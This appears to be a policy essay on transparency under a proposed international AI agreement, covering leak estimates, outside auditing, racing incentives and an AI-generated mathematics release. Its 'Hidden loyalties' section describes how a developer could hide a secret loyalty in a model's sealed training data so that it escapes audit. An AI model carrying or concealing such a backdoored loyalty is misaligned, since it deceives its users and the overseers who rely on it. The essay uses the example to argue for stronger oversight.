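The plan is meant to keep customers' conversations out of the public record. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* argues that this protection is weak, because the plan's guarantee that data centres will not store conversations covers only a very small share of the world's computing power. Governments would also have physical access to the traffic. Kokotajlo answered that the plan would still work with much more private use, and that the alternatives would probably lead to worse surveillance.

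### How much would leak

The planners considered two more secretive arrangements. Under filtered transparency, researchers would work inside a guarded site. Auditors from both countries would write reports on what was happening there, and the public would get redacted versions. Under algorithmic security, the researchers and auditors would have to stay on the site and could not communicate with anyone outside. (The planners also discuss banning large-scale AI research, which would leave no new methods to leak.)

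The third column of the table gives the planners' estimates of how much algorithmic progress would leak. The last column is an invented example, explained below.

| Arrangement | What leaves the research site | Share of algorithmic progress that leaks | Time for a covert project to match today's best model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total research transparency | Nearly everything except the sealed material | 67 percent | 6.6 years |
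| Filtered transparency | Redacted reports, and the researchers when they go home | 47 percent | 9.4 years |
| Algorithmic security | Almost nothing | 14 percent | 32 years |

In all three cases, finished weights would also travel to the data centres that serve customers.

The planners call these percentages very rough and say they are not security experts. The estimates depend on what kind of progress researchers make. A new architecture is easy to describe, so open research would reveal it, but a large, improved dataset could stay in the sealed database. Even total transparency therefore leaks only about two-thirds. Filtering still leaks nearly half because researchers can remember a method and tell someone about it after work. Confining them to the site prevents this, though the planners think the best-equipped spies might still succeed.

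Full openness would therefore leak 20 percentage points more than filtering. The difference is fairly small because filtering also leaks a lot, but it could still matter a great deal to a covert project (a secret effort to build advanced AI in breach of the agreement).

Suppose a covert project has 1 percent of the computing power that went into today's best model. To match that model, it needs methods 100 times as efficient. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues report that the computing power needed to match a given model halves about every eight months. At that pace, a project that received every new method would match today's best model in about 4.4 years. If it received only 67 percent of the progress and invented nothing itself, it would need 4.4 ÷ 0.67 = 6.6 years. If filtering cut that share to 47 percent, it would need 9.4 years, nearly three years longer.

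Plan A is supposed to slow the discovery of new algorithms, which would lengthen all of these times. The planners rely on this slowdown as their main protection against leaks. Publishing everything without it would be much more dangerous, because companies would keep discovering methods quickly and covert projects would get them without doing the research.

The percentages also leave out how quickly methods leak, which the extra-leak calculation for DeepSeek's R1 had to include. A method in a public database can help a covert project the same day, while one in a researcher's memory may take months to reach it. The 20-point gap therefore probably understates the real difference between openness and filtering.

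The planners recommend openness anyway because they worry more about bad regulation than about covert projects. But they also note that algorithms cannot be recalled once published. This is a reason not to start with full openness, since a government could move to it later from filtered reports but could not move back.

### How Kokotajlo changed his mind

Kokotajlo used to think openness about advanced AI was bad for humanity because it would start a race that someone careless or power-hungry would win. He explains why he changed his mind in *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical*, a 2025 AI Futures Project essay in which he defines AGI as AI at least as good as the best humans at every cognitive job. By then he thought rivals were already racing about as hard as they could, and that China's government would learn of a secret American project whether or not the American public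 did.

Kokotajlo guessed that AI companies usually had a new ability for three to nine months before announcing it, and expected them to keep AGI secret for longer. A few dozen people would then have to decide whether the most powerful AI in the world was safe. He compared this secrecy with that of the Manhattan Project, whose leaders tried to hide it from Congress, partly for fear of losing their funding, but failed to hide it from the Soviet Union.

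Kokotajlo's proposals in the essay were much milder than total research transparency. Once their models reached a certain score, companies would publish their internal models' best results. They would give at least 10,000 outside researchers monitored access to every model in internal use. They would also publish their argument that their work was safe, and let employees criticise it in public without asking permission. He thought this could put 10 to 1,000 times as much brainpower into checking those arguments and looking for dangerous behaviour.

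None of these measures required a company to publish its training methods, and the argument about spies does not apply to those methods, because China may know what an American model can do without knowing how to build one. According to the essay itself, revealing abilities and safety arguments would mostly tell China things it already knew, even if it lacked the weights and code. Other American companies and small open-weight developers probably have worse spies than China, so they might learn a lot more from publication.

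### What outside experts could find

A regulator deciding today whether to ban a training method would struggle to find independent advice, because most people who know the details work for the company that uses it. Showing the evidence to rival companies would help, since they have good reason to report a competitor's recklessness, but they share that competitor's interest in avoiding strict rules for the whole industry. If the research were public, academics and independent specialists could examine it too, and a court could check whether the regulator had treated the company fairly.

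On the blog Planned Obsolescence, Cotra, who dealt with companies' redactions while working on METR's risk report, supports publishing nearly all frontier AI research. A friend compared METR's questionnaire to checking a building's security by asking whether anyone knew of an unlocked door, without seeing the blueprints.

Openness would also make promises easier to enforce. Many AI companies say they intend to avoid putting too much training pressure on their models' chains of thought, so that these stay useful for monitoring, but several have accidentally applied some. The public now hears about such mistakes only if the company notices and admits them. Outsiders with the training records could find them independently, and could also object when a company followed the exact words of a rule but defeated its purpose.

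The planners concede that companies might avoid research that could embarrass them, as they might under incident reporting. If nearly all research were published, outsiders could partly make up for this by buying computing time and running the tests themselves, but they would still know less than the company's staff about where to look. Employees might also become more careful about what they wrote down.

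Cotra doubts that total research transparency will happen. It would require "strong-arming the world's most powerful companies" into giving up extremely valuable property and persuading the United States to give up much of its lead over China. Cotra expects overseers will have to rely on a more limited system of outside audits, and especially favors assessors who work inside companies. METR does this kind of work and would benefit from more of it, which makes Cotra's preference for full openness more persuasive.

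### Whether companies would stop racing

AI companies compete partly by finding better algorithms before their rivals. If everyone could see each discovery immediately, the company that made it would gain much less of an advantage.

A company may, for example, research models that reason in a form people cannot read because it fears a competitor will develop them first, even though many researchers would regret losing the ability to check a model's written reasoning. Under total transparency, the company would have less reason to try first, because it would see any serious attempt by a competitor and could copy the result. With confidential audits, it could still hope to keep the advantage, and might try to convince the auditors that the new method was harmless.

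Séb Krier, who works at an AI company, objects that forced publication would weaken property rights and discourage companies from inventing better algorithms. The AI Futures Project agrees that companies would have less incentive to invent them, but calls this "a feature, not a bug". The underlying disagreement is about whether AI should progress more slowly. Someone who expects superintelligence within a few years, and thinks nobody yet knows how to control it, will want companies to invest less in new methods, while someone who expects more gradual change will worry that slower progress would delay medicines and reduce economic growth.

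Mandatory publication might reduce safety research too, which should worry even people who want a slowdown. A company might spend less on developing a more reliable way to control its models if competitors got the method free. Governments could pay for safety research to make up for this, but they would have to decide which projects counted.

Companies would also keep competing over whatever remained secret. Since much of the training data would be sealed, they could move their best researchers from algorithms to datasets. Even total transparency would not equalise computing power, which the agreement would have to control separately.

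Publication should help companies in many countries catch up, which the planners see as protection against any one company or government becoming too powerful. It would also require an American president to give away part of a national advantage. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* puts the US lead over China at perhaps eight months and doubts that China feels threatened enough to accept such an intrusive deal. If the lead is small, the United States would lose less by giving it up, but China would also have less reason to offer anything in return.

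American law could be another obstacle, because even under an agreement with China, the government would still have to pay companies for trade secrets it took by forcing them to publish.

### Hidden loyalties

A developer could train a model to secretly favour the company or a particular politician while appearing to serve its users. If governments and armies relied on such a model, the developer could gain a great deal of power over them. The AI Futures Project argues that total research transparency would almost eliminate this danger because outsiders could follow every step of training.

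That claim is too strong if people cannot see the training data. In the discussion under *Our response to Séb Krier on Plan A*, one of the planners acknowledges that most of the data would be in the sealed database, where only AI models could fully audit it. A company could publish harmless-looking code and hide the loyalty in the training examples. AI auditors might find those examples, but the public would have to trust the auditors and would want to know who had trained them.

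One reader in the same discussion would rather examine a model's weights than its code and data, because researchers have more techniques for looking inside a finished model. The planner's intuition was the opposite. Weights are much more dangerous to publish, because removing the safeguards from a finished model takes far less computing power than training a new one from published code. A compromise would be to let outside experts run approved tests on the weights without copying them. Resident assessors could do much the same without publishing any methods.

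### 372 mathematical results at once

Most arguments for openness assume that outsiders can keep up with what companies publish. Mathematicians could test that assumption on October 6, 2026, when OpenAI released 722 papers on 372 mathematical problems, all by an internal model. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI fully solved 63 percent of the problems and solved special cases of another 27 percent. At least three of the results were important enough for a Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics.

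Leech and colleagues count complete formal proofs for 42 percent of the results, while Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* puts the share at about a third. These proofs are written in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. By either count, most of the results had no complete formal proof on the day, so people had to check the arguments themselves or wait for a formal version.

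OpenAI withdrew three of the 722 papers within a day. A single sign error had broken an argument in one paper and a construction that two others relied on, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). Fourteen more papers had needed repairs by October 10. Leech and colleagues consider such repairs normal for advanced mathematics. Together, these 17 papers make up 2.4 percent of the total. That figure is low, but few people could have read many of the other papers closely in four days.

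One of the most important results is a 199-page proof that the Riemann zeta function, which describes how prime numbers are spread out, has no zeros with a real part above 7/8. A computer has checked the proof, so a mathematician can learn what it establishes by reading the formal statement, which is only nine lines long and uses a standard definition.

The other is a 62-page proof that no algorithm can tell, for every polynomial equation with whole-number coefficients, whether it has a solution in fractions. It relies on two other new papers from the same release. Anyone checking it by hand would have to work through all three, and a mistake in either supporting paper could invalidate the main result.

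### What OpenAI kept back

A week before the release, mathematicians in the Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence at the Institute for Advanced Study published recommendations for AI companies, *Responsible Release of AI-Generated Mathematics* (2026). The group had received over 600 replies to a survey of mathematicians. OpenAI says it drew on the group's advice. The right-hand column below combines OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* with the counts by Leech and colleagues and Quanta Magazine.

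| What the mathematicians asked for | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|
| Stop testing advanced problems on models that other scientists cannot use | Used an unreleased model |
| Release important results as soon as possible | Released 722 papers together |
| Use a repository that no AI company controls | Used its own GitHub repository and said it was exploring alternatives |
| Publish the prompts and a summary of the model's reasoning for every result | Published both for only ten results |
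| Give the time and estimated cost of each result | Estimated the computing used, on average about three hours of ChatGPT Pro thinking per result |
| Say how many comparable problems the model failed to solve | Disclosed that it had tried about 4,000 problems |
| Provide formal proofs as far as possible | Provided them for between a third and 42 percent of results, and promised more |
| Pay for work to understand the results, with independent nonprofits choosing what to fund | Promised to fund workshops, conferences and special programmes |

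The Association for Human Mathematics' *AHM Statement on OpenAI’s October 6 Release of Mathematical Documents* (2026) accuses OpenAI of ignoring the advisory group's central premise and calls the release "a demonstration of power". OpenAI did disregard the group's first request. But the group also wanted companies to publish important results as soon as possible, and OpenAI would have broken that recommendation by holding back hundreds of papers until people understood them. A more practical complaint is that OpenAI could have done more work before the release. The group had asked companies, rather than mathematicians, to search for earlier research that deserved credit and to make each paper readable.

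The number of attempts was one of the most useful things OpenAI disclosed. The model solved 372 of about 4,000 problems, or roughly 9 percent, compared with 45 percent in an earlier announcement. The two sets of problems may have differed in difficulty, but without the total, readers could easily have thought the model was much more reliable than it was, just as people can misjudge a drug when they don't know about its failed trials.

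The release also gave competitors useful information without revealing how OpenAI had trained the model. Leech and colleagues very roughly estimate that an average result cost between $100 and $1,000 in computing. They infer that OpenAI did not need the teams of 10,000 AI agents it had used before, so a competitor could learn that one good model might be enough. Total research transparency would also have revealed the training method, the remaining prompts and more than 3,600 unsuccessful attempts.

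### Who could check the research

Mathematicians are getting better tools for handling such large volumes of research. In September 2026, Anthropic used a large group of AI agents to write a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, first proved in the 1990s, in 11 days. By November 9, Anthropic could do this in 30 hours, according to Quanta Magazine. The startup Axiom Math then formalised the classification of finite simple groups, a result spread across tens of thousands of pages, and found 96 minor errors in 47 published papers.

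At that pace, formal checking could catch up with a release like OpenAI's fairly soon. People would still need time to understand the ideas, and the advisory group considers that understanding the main purpose of mathematics. People would also need access to good AI models. If only the largest companies could check one another's work, publishing it would do much less to free regulators from relying on those companies.

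AI research would be harder to check than mathematics. Lean can confirm that a proof is correct, but no program can certify that a training method will produce a model that never deceives anyone. Researchers would have to train models, test them in many situations and argue about what the results meant. A company that doubted a result could repeat its own large training run. A university might be able to afford only a small version, and some dangerous behaviour may appear only in large models. Under Plan A, outsiders would have to buy their computing time at the research sites. Unless governments paid for some of it, a frontier developer's competitors would still be best able to check its work.
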